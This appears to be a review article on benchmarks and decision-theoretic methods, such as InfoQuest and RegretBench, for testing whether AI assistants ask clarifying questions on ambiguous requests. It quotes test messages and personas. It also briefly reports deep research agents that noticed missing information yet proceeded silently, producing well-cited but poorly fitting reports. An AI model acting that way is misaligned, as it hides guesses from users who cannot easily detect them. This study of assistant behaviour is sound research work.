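# Generating ambiguous user requests that test whether an assistant asks clarifying questions

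## What these messages are and what they test

People often send AI assistants requests that leave out something the answer depends on. To test how an assistant handles this, researchers write a short opening message that several quite different users could have sent, and pair it with facts about one user that the assistant can learn only by asking. *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) built from 500 of these messages, which a language model wrote. The instructions to that model include an example: "Could you help me figure out the right temperature and timing for this?" They also include personas, which are one-line descriptions of imagined users. A chef who specialises in French cuisine or a chemistry professor in the middle of an experiment might send this message, but a restaurant critic writing reviews would have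 little reason to.

An assistant that receives the message can guess what the user means. It might assume a kitchen and give the oven temperature for a roast chicken, which is useless to the chemist and probably to the chef, who may be making something else, such as custard. It can give a generic answer, which is broad advice that doesn't depend on the user's situation, such as starting low, using a thermometer and checking often. It can cover several readings, with one paragraph on cooking and another on laboratory reactions. Or it can ask a clarifying question, one whose answer would change the best reply, such as "What are you heating?"

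Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, use a finer list of response types. It includes refusals and separates replies with up to three questions ("clarify") from those with more ("interrogate"). The cut-off reflects the effort users spend answering. An assistant that asked unlimited questions could learn nearly everything about the user, but no sensible user would put up with it.

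When an assistant guesses at missing information instead of asking for it, the guess can be hard to spot. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web and the scientific literature and write long reports, on incomplete questions. The agents often failed to notice that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking. Their reports met the original need less well than reports on complete questions, but the citations supported the claims about as often, so a reader who checked the references would have found little wrong.

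Generic answers are easier to recognise. One InfoQuest user wanted to connect with more people "who understand what I'm going through". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replied with seven suggestions, including support groups, online forums and hashtags, and then kept giving more lists of seven. The user was a social media influencer who wanted a wider audience for posts about mental health, but the assistant never tried to find this out.

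### Ambiguity and missing detail

A request can be incomplete because it is ambiguous or because it lacks necessary details. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. "Help me work on this text" is ambiguous because the user may want a translation or a summary. "Recommend a laptop" has one reading, but the budget and intended use are missing.

Whether a message is ambiguous depends on the earlier conversation as well as its wording. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) gives the example "Why can it fly?" After a conversation about a helicopter and a drum, common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the helicopter. If the conversation also mentioned an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl. For an opening message, the assistant has only the wording and its assumptions about the people who usually write such messages.

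The distinction affects which replies can work. When a request has only a few readings, an assistant can answer all of them at once. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to do this. Asked to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, such a system returns two database queries, each labelled with the reading it serves. One applies the budget to both genres and the other only to thrillers. The user picks one, and the assistant doesn't have to ask a question. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five readings per request, and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. Requests with missing details tend to exceed that limit quickly. For example, answering every reading of a request for a laptop recommendation would mean covering every combination of budget, weight and purpose.

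Researchers differ on whether ambiguous requests count as underspecified. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, defines an underspecified request as one that nobody can fulfil without the missing information, and an ambiguous request as one with several readings that each lead to a complete answer. *QuestBench* (2025) also sets ambiguity aside and studies reasoning problems in which exactly one question supplies the missing information. Herlihy and colleagues call a query underspecified whenever it leaves the user's goal uncertain, which includes both kinds.

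InfoQuest's messages combine ambiguity with missing detail. Whether the user means a kitchen or a laboratory is ambiguous, but once the assistant knows it is talking to a chef, it still doesn't know the dish, the quantity or the equipment. De Oliveira and colleagues describe their messages as ambiguous, but much of what the assistant has to discover is missing detail, such as a limited budget or a busy timetable.

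### The parts of a test

The test starts with a single opening message from the user, which De Oliveira and colleagues call a seed message. The assistant does not see the hidden context, which consists of the user's goal, the obstacle in the way, and the constraints that a good solution has to respect. The message about finding people who understand comes with two hidden contexts, one for the influencer and one for an international student who wants a supportive social circle and does not know where to begin. The student has a full academic schedule, little money for social activities, a language barrier, cultural differences to deal with, and trouble finding resources on campus. The opening message is worded identically in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell from it which user has written.

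A simulated user then takes over the user's side of the conversation. This is a language model with the hidden context in its instructions, used because no one can write replies in advance to every question an assistant might ask. InfoQuest uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and instructs it to write one short sentence at a time, reveal at most one fact per message, and answer only the first question if the assistant asks several at once.

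After each message from the assistant, a judge model scores what the assistant has done against written criteria. In InfoQuest, the judge is a separate model, Selene 1 Mini, and the criteria are a checklist of five yes/no items. For the student, one item is whether the assistant asked about the academic schedule in order to advise on managing time. The conversation ends when every item is satisfied or after ten turns. The score is the number of items satisfied, and the number of turns measures efficiency.

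A simpler score is the ask rate, the share of opening messages to which the assistant responds with a clarifying question. Researchers can compute it without a simulated user because it needs only the assistant's first reply. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported a rate below 11% for seven models on incomplete queries from real users. The ask rate is easy to misread by itself because an assistant that always asked would score 100%. Some tests therefore include clear controls, which are requests that need no clarification, to catch over-asking. An assistant over-asks when it questions a user whose request was already clear, or asks a question whose answer would change nothing.

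### Why the message has to be built on purpose

A direct answer counts as a failure only if the assistant needed more information to answer well, and many incomplete requests can be answered well without it. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classed more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that a good reply was difficult without the missing facts. Another category covered queries with minor gaps, which an assistant can still answer well. A test that mixed the two kinds and penalised every direct reply would wrongly mark down good answers to queries with minor gaps.

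A related problem is that a model can use background knowledge to answer correctly without asking for missing information. MediQ is a medical benchmark that opens each case with only part of the patient's information and expects the model to ask for more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, report that a model with 30 billion parameters gets roughly 60–70% of the cases right from the incomplete opening alone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can ask for what it needs. To address this, they build families of problems that begin identically but have different answers, so that guessing the likeliest answer fails on the rest of the family. They also record whether the model gathered enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether its final answer was right.

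*LHAW* removes information from a task, has agents attempt it, and labels the gap "outcome-critical", "divergent" or "benign" according to how their runs end. A gap is "outcome-critical" only if the agents consistently fail. This is a sound check for tasks with a definite end state, but it is harder to apply to open-ended advice, where there is no agreed point at which the assistant has failed.

The chef and the chemist are deliberately chosen so that no single temperature suits both, and an assistant that commits to one fails at least one plausible sender. This method doesn't always produce a message that needs a clarifying question. InfoQuest's published examples include "Can you explain the significance of the year 1960?", and a short account of that year's main events seems a fair first reply.

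### Earlier datasets

The idea that one message could come from several people who want different things comes from research on web search. A search engine can respond to an unclear query with a page of mixed results and let the user pick. A conversational system returns only one result or a handful, so it has more to gain from asking a clarifying question first. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani, Crestani and Croft, 2019) gives the example of two users, Alice and Robin, who both type "dinosaur" but want completely different things.

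The Qulac dataset splits 198 search topics from an existing research collection into 762 facets, each representing what one user wants. The collection already distinguished "ambiguous" topics, which have distinct interpretations, from "faceted" ones, which are underspecified and have several aspects. Crowdworkers wrote clarifying questions for each topic and then answered them from the point of view of each facet, producing more than 10,000 question–answer pairs. This fixed bank of questions served the purpose that a simulated user does now, but a system could ask only the questions in it. In an idealised experiment, one good question improved the relevance of the top search result by over 170%, though this doesn't show whether a real system would choose that question.

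ClariQ followed a year later as a public competition. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, split the problem into when to ask and what to ask. Each request, such as "What is Fickle Creek Farm", has a label from 1 to 4 for how much it needs clarification. The training set has 237 topics, of which 141 are faceted, 57 are ambiguous and 39 are labelled "single", so it also includes requests that are neither faceted nor ambiguous. In a second stage, the organisers planned to test the best systems with real people. They warned entrants against turning the conversation into a guessing game, such as one where the system keeps guessing what the user wants to know about Zurich zoo until it reaches the number of elephants.

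For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) collected 14,042 factual questions that people had typed into Google. They had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer and found that over half the questions had more than one. For example, the answer to when the first Harry Potter film came out could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it opened in cinemas. Few people would notice this ambiguity before looking up the answer, whereas the gap in the temperature message is obvious. The task in *AmbigQA* is to give all the plausible answers, each with a reworded question that fits it. It doesn't involve asking the user for clarification, and Min and colleagues present the complete list as an alternative to prolonging the exchange.

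Later researchers have nevertheless used these questions to study whether models ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The gap is striking but somewhat overstated, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to answer yes. Su and Cardie's scheme would also count a reply that gave both Harry Potter dates as an answer, although it leaves the user with nothing to clarify.

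CLAMBER, from 2024, is a typology with a test attached. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, sort unclear queries into three dimensions and eight categories:

| Dimension | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The query clashes with what the model knows | Unfamiliar entity; contradiction | The price of a "Samsung Chromecast" |
| The words have several meanings | Lexical; semantic | "Tell me about the source of Nile" (the river or a board game) |
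| The query is well formed but lacks something the answer needs | Who; when; where; what | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" |

The last row is another name for missing detail. The categories contain about 12,000 queries, and a large share of these are clear, so a model has to distinguish them from the ambiguous ones. Models of the time, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, did poorly at this. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them examples helped only marginally, and made some of the smaller ones overconfident.

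Personas entered with STaR-GATE, whose purpose was training. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, took 550 everyday requests and 110 personas generated by GPT-4, and crossed them within separate training and test groups to get 25,500 prompts. Three models then play parts. The Questioner sees only the request and may ask about the user. The Roleplayer answers as the persona. The Oracle, which sees both request and persona, writes an ideal reply. For request *t*, persona *u* and ideal reply *g*, training aims to raise

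log p(*g* | *t*, *s*),

where *s* is the conversation between Questioner and Roleplayer, and *p* is the probability that the original, untrained model gives to the ideal reply after reading that conversation. A good question, on this definition, is one whose answer makes the ideal reply easier to predict. From ten simulated conversations per prompt the method keeps the best one and trains the Questioner on it.

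After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. A version trained on questions alone became worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained the model on replies that used what it had learned by asking.

STaR-GATE pairs personas with requests regardless of whether that person would make the request, and some of the requests hardly call for a clarifying question. For example, "What type of wine goes best with steak?" has a good direct answer, even if knowing the user's tastes would improve it. InfoQuest instead starts from the personas and has a model write a request to fit them.

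## When ambiguity makes asking the best response

An assistant doesn't always need to ask a question when a message has several readings. Decision theory, which compares actions by their average result over everything that might be true, offers a way to tell when it should. The assistant doesn't know who sent the message, but it can compare possible replies by how well each would serve each possible sender. Asking a question is one of those replies, and its drawback is that the user has to read the question, write an answer and wait.

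### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A message has two possible readings, one about a kitchen and one about a laboratory. An answer tailored to one reading scores 1 if that reading is right and 0 if it is wrong. A generic answer scores 0.6 under either reading. A reply that covers both readings scores 0.85, because it contains the right answer along with material the user has to skip. If the assistant asks which reading is right, it can then answer correctly, so asking scores 1 minus a penalty for asking.

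| Reply | Readings 50/50, asking costs 0.1 | Readings 50/50, asking costs 0.2 | Readings 95/5, asking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Generic answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cover both readings | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Best reply | Ask | Cover both | Guess |

The message is equally ambiguous in the first two columns, but the best reply changes because the penalty for asking is higher in the second. When the two readings are equally likely, asking is the best reply only if the penalty is below 0.15. When one reading has a probability of 0.95, a guess is right so often that asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.05.

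Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let *b* be the assistant's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each reading, and let V(*b*) be the average payoff of the best reply it could send now. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σ p(*y* | *q*, *b*) · V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and *b*ᵧ is the belief after hearing *y*. The assistant subtracts the cost of asking, picks the question with the highest result, and asks it only if that result is above zero.

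In the 50/50 example, V(*b*) is 0.85 and the payoff after a fully informative answer is 1, so the question is worth 0.15. With the same uncertainty, the question would be worth 0.4 if the assistant could not cover both readings, because its best immediate reply would then be the generic answer. It would be worth 0.5 if the generic answer were unavailable too.

The rule is harder to apply than to state, because a language model has to estimate the probabilities. Dong and colleagues tested it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 points, against 3.65 for the best of the simpler policies they had tuned, which asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a set level of confidence. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent kept asking when it should have stopped and scored −0.96, when never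 asking would have scored 0.

### What an opening message must satisfy

The same arithmetic gives the conditions for an opening message that really calls for a question. Write *p* for the probability of the likeliest reading, *g* for the value of the best generic answer, *m* for the value of the best combined answer and *c* for the cost of asking. If the question settles the matter, asking is the best reply when

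*c* < 1 − max(*p*, *g*, *m*).

This inequality fails if *p*, *g* or *m* is too high, so a message writer has to keep all three low.

**Asking is the best response only when no reading dominates.** Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, give the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly ever does. They measured how much clarification helped GPT-3 and four Llama 2 models on questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with several plausible answers. When every reading counted equally, a clarifying exchange raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they drew the readings from annotators' original answers, which favours common readings, the gain was 10 points. Four of the five models showed this pattern. A test that weights rare and common readings equally therefore tends to exaggerate how much users would gain from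 being asked.

**The readings must need different answers.** The chef and the chemist want different temperatures, but if both had asked how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, the same formula would answer both. The assistant would have no reason to ask which of them sent the request, even though it wouldn't know. In the worked example, this would raise the value of a guess to 1, so asking would be worse than guessing if it carried any penalty.

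**Asking is the best response only when generic and combined answers would be poor.** Saparina and Lapata favour answering several readings at once, but they describe cases where ordinary combined replies fail. Long answers can overwhelm the user, some pairs of readings contradict each other, and two database queries may produce tables of different shapes that don't merge naturally.

The number of readings also matters, and people seem to take it into account. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how they would reply in situations such as a customer asking what drinks a bar has. Participants could list everything, list only one category, such as soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. When there were four drinks, uncertainty about the customer's taste led more participants to list everything but had no clear effect on how often they asked.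 When there were eight, it led more of them to ask.

Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted a model with almost the same payoffs as the worked example: 1 for a partial list that suits the customer, 0 for one that doesn't, and 1 minus a penalty for the full list. The estimated penalty was 0.11 with four drinks and 0.32 with eight, so the full list was worth about 0.89 and 0.68 respectively. The scenarios were imaginary and nobody had to recite the drinks, so these figures describe hypothetical choices. They still support the idea that a message with many readings is a better test of asking than a message with two.

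A useful clarifying question must distinguish between the readings as well as be easy to answer. "Is this for work?" is easy to answer, but both the chef and the chemist would say yes. "What are you heating?" is about as easy and shows which of them is writing. If the assistant needed two questions, and each lowered the value of asking by 0.1, asking would be worth 0.8 and covering both readings would again be better. This is a problem for messages missing a lot of detail, because one question seldom settles everything.

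The assistant also has to be able to use the user's answer. Zhang and Choi separate uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty about the facts, and a reply resolves only the first. In one of their tests, models chose between two French translations of an ambiguous English sentence. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50% to 86%, but the Llama 2 models did slightly worse with it than without, which Zhang and Choi attribute to weak French. For a model like that, asking is worth much less than it would be if clarification guaranteed a correct answer.

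### When the user can correct a wrong guess

In the worked example, a wrong answer is final. In a chat, the user can often reply "no, I meant the lab", so a guess works as a kind of question. Suppose a correction carries a penalty of *d* for the user, and the assistant then gets the answer right. Guessing is then worth 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*. With two equally likely readings and a *d* of 0.1, guessing is worth 0.95, which is better than asking if a question carries the same penalty. At these odds, asking is better only if the penalty for a correction is more than twice the penalty for a question.

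In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes this comparison. It lists the user's possible intentions, simulates how a user with each intention would respond to a question or to an answer, and chooses whichever has the higher expected net benefit. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions in two versions, one where the conversation ended after the first answer and another where a simulated user could correct that answer. In the tests on a small Llama model, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for this agent but increased it for every other method.

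This strengthens the case for guessing, but only when the user can see and reverse the mistake. A second answer is little help to a chemist who has already heated the sample. Wen and colleagues' research reports had good citations but fit the user's needs poorly, and a user who received one might never send a correction. Counting every guess as a failure assumes that wrong guesses are harmful, so the test's hidden context has to make them harmful.

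### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Many methods for deciding when to ask look at uncertainty alone. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of reading *i* and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely readings have an entropy of 1 bit. At 95/5, the entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.

The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces entropy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, who train a model with an approximation of it as the reward, write it as

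E[H(*G* | *x*) − H(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*)],

where *G* is the user's goal, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question, and the average is over the possible answers *A*. A question that fully separates the readings gains 1 bit at 50/50 and 0.29 bits at 95/5. The measure thus gets something right, since it ranks a question about an evenly split message above one about a message with a dominant reading.

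Zhang and Choi use entropy to decide which requests to ask about. Their method has a model write a clarifying question, generates ten answers a user might give, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures the entropy across the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, giving an entropy of 0.72 bits. Zhang and Choi then let each system ask about a fixed share of requests, such as the 30% with the highest entropy. With GPT-3 on factual questions, this achieved 49% of the improvement from clarifying every request, compared with about 30% if the requests had been chosen at random. With the smaller Llama 2 chat model it achieved 26%, so the estimates weren't reliable across models.

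### Why information gain is not value to the user

A user's answer can reduce the assistant's uncertainty without changing its reply. In the 50/50 example, if the answer points to the right reading only 80% of the time, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a gain of 0.28 bits. But a guess is now worth 0.8, still less than the 0.85 for covering both readings, so the assistant sends the same reply as it would have without asking. The question has a value of zero, and the user has had to answer it. At 95/5, a question that settles the matter gains almost the same amount, 0.29 bits, and is worth 0.05 before subtracting the burden on the user.

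*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes the limiting case, in which an answer does not change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions, or the worth of its options. Such an answer cannot have positive value as information. The hint in the example also has no value, even though it does change the assistant's beliefs.

Some of the uncertainty may also concern things the user doesn't care about, and entropy doesn't take the purpose of the request into account. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either answer would fill a gap in the request, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food.

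It has no term for the stakes either. Dong and colleagues gave a correct animal in their guessing game a value of 1 and a correct diagnosis a value of 10, and subtracted 0.05 for each question in both tasks. A question that raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point adds 0.01 in the guessing game and 0.1 in the diagnosis task, so it is worth asking only in the diagnosis task. Their agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

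Human behaviour fits this only in part. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues had people rate how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. The possible mistakes ranged from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined to ask when the stakes were higher, but this effect was small compared with the effect of any ambiguity. Going from two possible actions to three made no clear difference.

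Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two objectives by running the same agent with each. With the small Llama model and no corrections, the agent that pursued value to the user reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version that pursued information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The difference in correctness is too small to matter much, so the extra questions had no practical benefit. The users were simulated and did not get tired or annoyed as they answered.

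Researchers still use information gain despite this. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, describes a method that generates several candidate questions, simulates the user's reply to each, and selects the question that most reduces the spread of answers from a group of models. Because the method measures the spread of final answers rather than of user intentions, it should ignore differences in intention that don't affect the answer. It still doesn't measure how much a better answer is worth to the user.

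### Scoring the whole conversation

RegretBench applies the idea of payoff minus cost to a complete conversation. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *One More Turn, Less Regret*) built it mainly from existing collections of ambiguous factual questions, with a smaller set of product searches. They filtered out questions whose ambiguity a reader couldn't see. Each message comes with a graph of the possible intents and the variables that tell them apart. For example, if a question could be about a male or a female contestant, gender is a variable, and each intent has a value for it.

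The assistant sees only the message and can ask anything in its own words. The software matches its question to the nearest variable in the graph. A simulated user then answers according to the hidden intent, and the software updates the probability of each intent. If the question matches no variable, the software marks it as unsupported and the probabilities stay as they were. The reward for a conversation is

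R = U − C − P.

U is 1 if the assistant ends with the correct intent and 0 otherwise. C is a length penalty proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) the assistant produces. P is the sum of other penalties, for events such as asking an unsupported question, asking a question after the intent is already clear, or failing to answer before the limit of five questioning turns. The score for a message is the equally weighted average over its intents.

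These choices closely match the conditions above. RegretBench weights all readings equally, so none dominates in the test, even if real users would usually mean one of them. It also gives no partial credit, so a generic answer gets nothing comparable to the 0.6 in the worked example. Asking is therefore more attractive in RegretBench than in a setting where a broad answer is of some use.

Regret is a reference planner's reward minus the tested model's reward on the same message. The planner works directly with the intents and variables in the graph, which are hidden from the model, so zero regret would be a very demanding target. Normalised regret divides this difference by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than answering at once, and above 1 means it did worse.

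| Model | Correct intent | Average questioning turns | Token cost | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 4.58 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

These results are for the factual questions with a cooperative simulated user. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the correct intent about equally often, but Scout took nearly twice as many turns and incurred more penalties. By this measure, Scout did barely better by asking questions than it would have by answering immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than GPT-4.1, but its longer conversations offset that advantage.

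K2-Think V2 is the extreme case, with a success rate of 74% and a reward of −4.24. It asks too many questions, but most of the loss comes from the length of its output, since its token penalty per questioning turn was about eleven times that of Llama 4 Scout. The length would be a burden to users only if they had to read the output or wait for it. With a lower penalty per token, K2-Think V2's score would no longer be negative, and it would look like a mediocre model that asks too much.

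The value of asking also depended on how the user answered. The reward of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when the simulated user gave vague replies, and to 0.40 when the user sometimes contradicted himself. Llama 4 Maverick's reward fell less, from 0.56 to 0.53 and 0.49. It found the user's intent almost as often as before but needed more turns. On product searches, none of the three models tested gained appreciably by asking, even though a request could match several products. The best of them had a normalised regret of 0.99.

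Ta and colleagues list several limitations of their benchmark. Some graphs may contain weak or redundant variables, and their filter may have removed cases of subtle ambiguity. The software can mark a useful question as unsupported, and simulated users don't fully capture how people behave. Regret is relative to a planner restricted to the benchmark's own intents, costs and turn limit, not to the best possible conversation. They also note that the right balance between success and cost depends on the application, and that in high-stakes settings an extra confirmation may be better than a short exchange.

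## How InfoQuest writes a message that fits two personas but not a third

InfoQuest builds its messages from personas, whereas RegretBench reuses existing questions. De Oliveira and colleagues take three personas, A, B and C, and have a language model write one message that A and B might both send but C would not. C is not used again. A model then writes two hidden contexts for the message, one for A and one for B. With two contexts each, the 500 messages give 1,000 scenarios.

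De Oliveira and colleagues presented the method in 2025 at a workshop on models that improve themselves without human supervision, and they suggest using its output for training as well as testing. That makes a faulty message more harmful, because a model trained on it could learn a bad habit.

### Where the personas come from

The personas come from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion short descriptions that Ge, Chan and colleagues built automatically from web data in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, who used the collection in *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) to vary how models label toxic posts, explain that Ge and colleagues showed a language model a web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The answer became a persona. The public release, Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024),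 contains 200,000 personas and comes with a warning about possible inaccuracies.

A persona made this way may have a vivid interest but no clear needs. InfoQuest's published samples include "A football coach who has never seen Josh Woods play", and it is hard to guess what this coach would ask an assistant. Another is a badminton player whose tough play keeps "forcing them" to improve, with no indication of who "they" are. *DeepPersona* (2025), which describes a system for generating much longer profiles, criticises existing synthetic personas as shallow and reports better coverage of personal attributes than PersonaHub.

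Short persona descriptions make it harder to exclude C than to fit A and B. A model only has to imagine one plausible need to write a message that a chef might send, but it has to know what a restaurant critic doesn't need to write one that the critic wouldn't send. A job title is poor evidence of that, since restaurant critics also cook at home.

### The prompt

The prompt contains the example of the chef, the chemist and the critic, followed by three new personas and five numbered requirements. A sixth requirement, natural wording, appears in the general instructions. For each requirement, the table gives a test and an invented message that the requirement rules out.

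| The message must | Example it rules out | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Be a single sentence | A paragraph describing the dish, the oven and the deadline | Count the sentences with a program |
| Be a request that text chat can resolve | "Can you come and look at my oven?" | Give a writer all the hidden facts and see whether a satisfactory reply is possible |
| Apply equally well to A and B | "How long should I roast this duck?" | Show readers the message and both personas, and ask who sent it |
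| Clearly not fit C | "Can you help me with something?" | Ask the same readers whether C could have sent it |
| Be ambiguous enough to need follow-up questions | "How do I convert Fahrenheit to Celsius?" | Write the best reply possible without asking, and check it against both hidden contexts |
| Sound like a real person | "I require guidance on a thermal process." | Compare it with messages from real users |

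The first requirement is easy to enforce, but it limits a message's length rather than how much information it contains. "How long should I roast a two-kilo duck in a fan oven?" is a single sentence and leaves the assistant little to ask. The requirement also excludes a short question followed by a pasted document, though such a message can be very ambiguous if the user doesn't explain what the document is for.

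The fifth requirement is the most important and the vaguest. It leaves the model to decide whether an assistant would need to ask a clarifying question, and there is no requirement that A and B need different answers. The instruction to fit both contexts equally well may encourage messages that the same answer would fit, such as the Fahrenheit question.

A stricter prompt would make the model show its reasoning. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), another benchmark of clarifying questions, has its generator write an ambiguous request, a clarifying question and an explanation of the ambiguity for each example. InfoQuest could also require the best answer for A and the best answer for B, and discard the message if either answer would satisfy both users. The message would still need to be tested, because a model can write a plausible explanation for a bad message. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026)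 includes one such test, in which a model must answer each candidate question without asking the user anything.

Natural wording is hard to test on messages this short. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models write users' first messages and scored them with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram's average score for human authorship was 90% for real users' messages and 0–3% for messages from assistant models playing users. Newer assistant models still did badly in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, by Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), which scored the user's side of whole conversations with three detectors. A conversation passed if at least one detector rated it at 50% or more. Even under this lenient rule, the best assistant model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed only 10.2% of the time.

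These results make it likely that InfoQuest's messages differ from real ones, but the messages are too short for the same detectors to judge one by one. Naous and colleagues tested only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, and Gul and colleagues joined a user's messages until they passed 100 words. The ten example messages that de Oliveira and colleagues print have 9 to 17 words each.

Checking many messages together is more practical because it reveals repeated phrases. Five of the ten messages begin "I need", and five contain "how to best". Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's first messages were also less varied than real users', scoring 74% on a measure of vocabulary diversity, compared with 94%. Gul and colleagues trained a small model to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, and a version trained on short opening messages could flag the worst of a batch.

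### What persona C is for

Without C, a model could satisfy the other requirements by writing "Can you help me with something?" every time, since that request fits any two personas equally and always needs a follow-up. But a test made of such messages would measure little more than whether an assistant can ask what the user needs help with. De Oliveira and colleagues exclude C to give each message enough direction for a meaningful conversation. In the prompt's example, the chef and the critic both work with food, so a message that excludes the critic has to be about preparing something.

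A message that anyone could send can still call for a clarifying question. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which trains models to seek information over several turns, gives an example from the STaR-GATE task: "Can you recommend a good dinner recipe?" Almost anybody might ask this, but a good answer depends on the person's diet, skill and time. The assistant in InfoQuest also never talks to C, so a message that C could have sent may still be a fair test for A and B. The benchmark loses variety, though, because many such messages would be much alike.

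Excluding one persona also does little to prevent general messages. The model has C's description when it writes, so it can avoid C's job and still produce a message that thousands of other people might send. A fairer check would draw new personas after the message is written. If half of all personas could send a message, it would have an even chance of passing against one random new persona, but only about one chance in a million of passing against twenty.

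### Fit as a probability

Fit is a matter of degree, so it helps to express it as a probability. Let P(*m* | A) be the probability that persona A would send message *m*. Any exact sentence is very unlikely, so only the ratios between personas matter. P(*m* | A) and P(*m* | B) should be about equal, and P(*m* | C) should be much smaller. If all three personas are equally likely to write in, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is the sender:

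P(A | *m*) = P(*m* | A) / [P(*m* | A) + P(*m* | B) + P(*m* | C)].

An ideal message gives A and B a probability of one half each, and C a probability of zero.

*Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* (Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts, 2020) addresses a problem with the same structure. The goal is to write a caption that identifies which group an image belongs to without singling out one image in the group. If the group consists of red squares of different sizes, the right caption is "a red square". "A square" is too vague, because it also describes blue squares outside the group, and "a small red square" is too specific, because it excludes the larger ones.

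Their score for a caption combines a term for identifying the group with a term for fitting its members evenly. A simplified version for personas is

score = (1 − β) log₂ *q* + β *h*,

where *q* is the probability that the sender is either A or B, *h* is the entropy in bits of the split between A and B, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. Nie and colleagues also subtract a penalty for wording that their original captioning model would be unlikely to produce, which corresponds to the requirement for natural wording.

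The probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.5.

| Message | Chef | Chemist | Critic | *q* | *h* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you help me with something?" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
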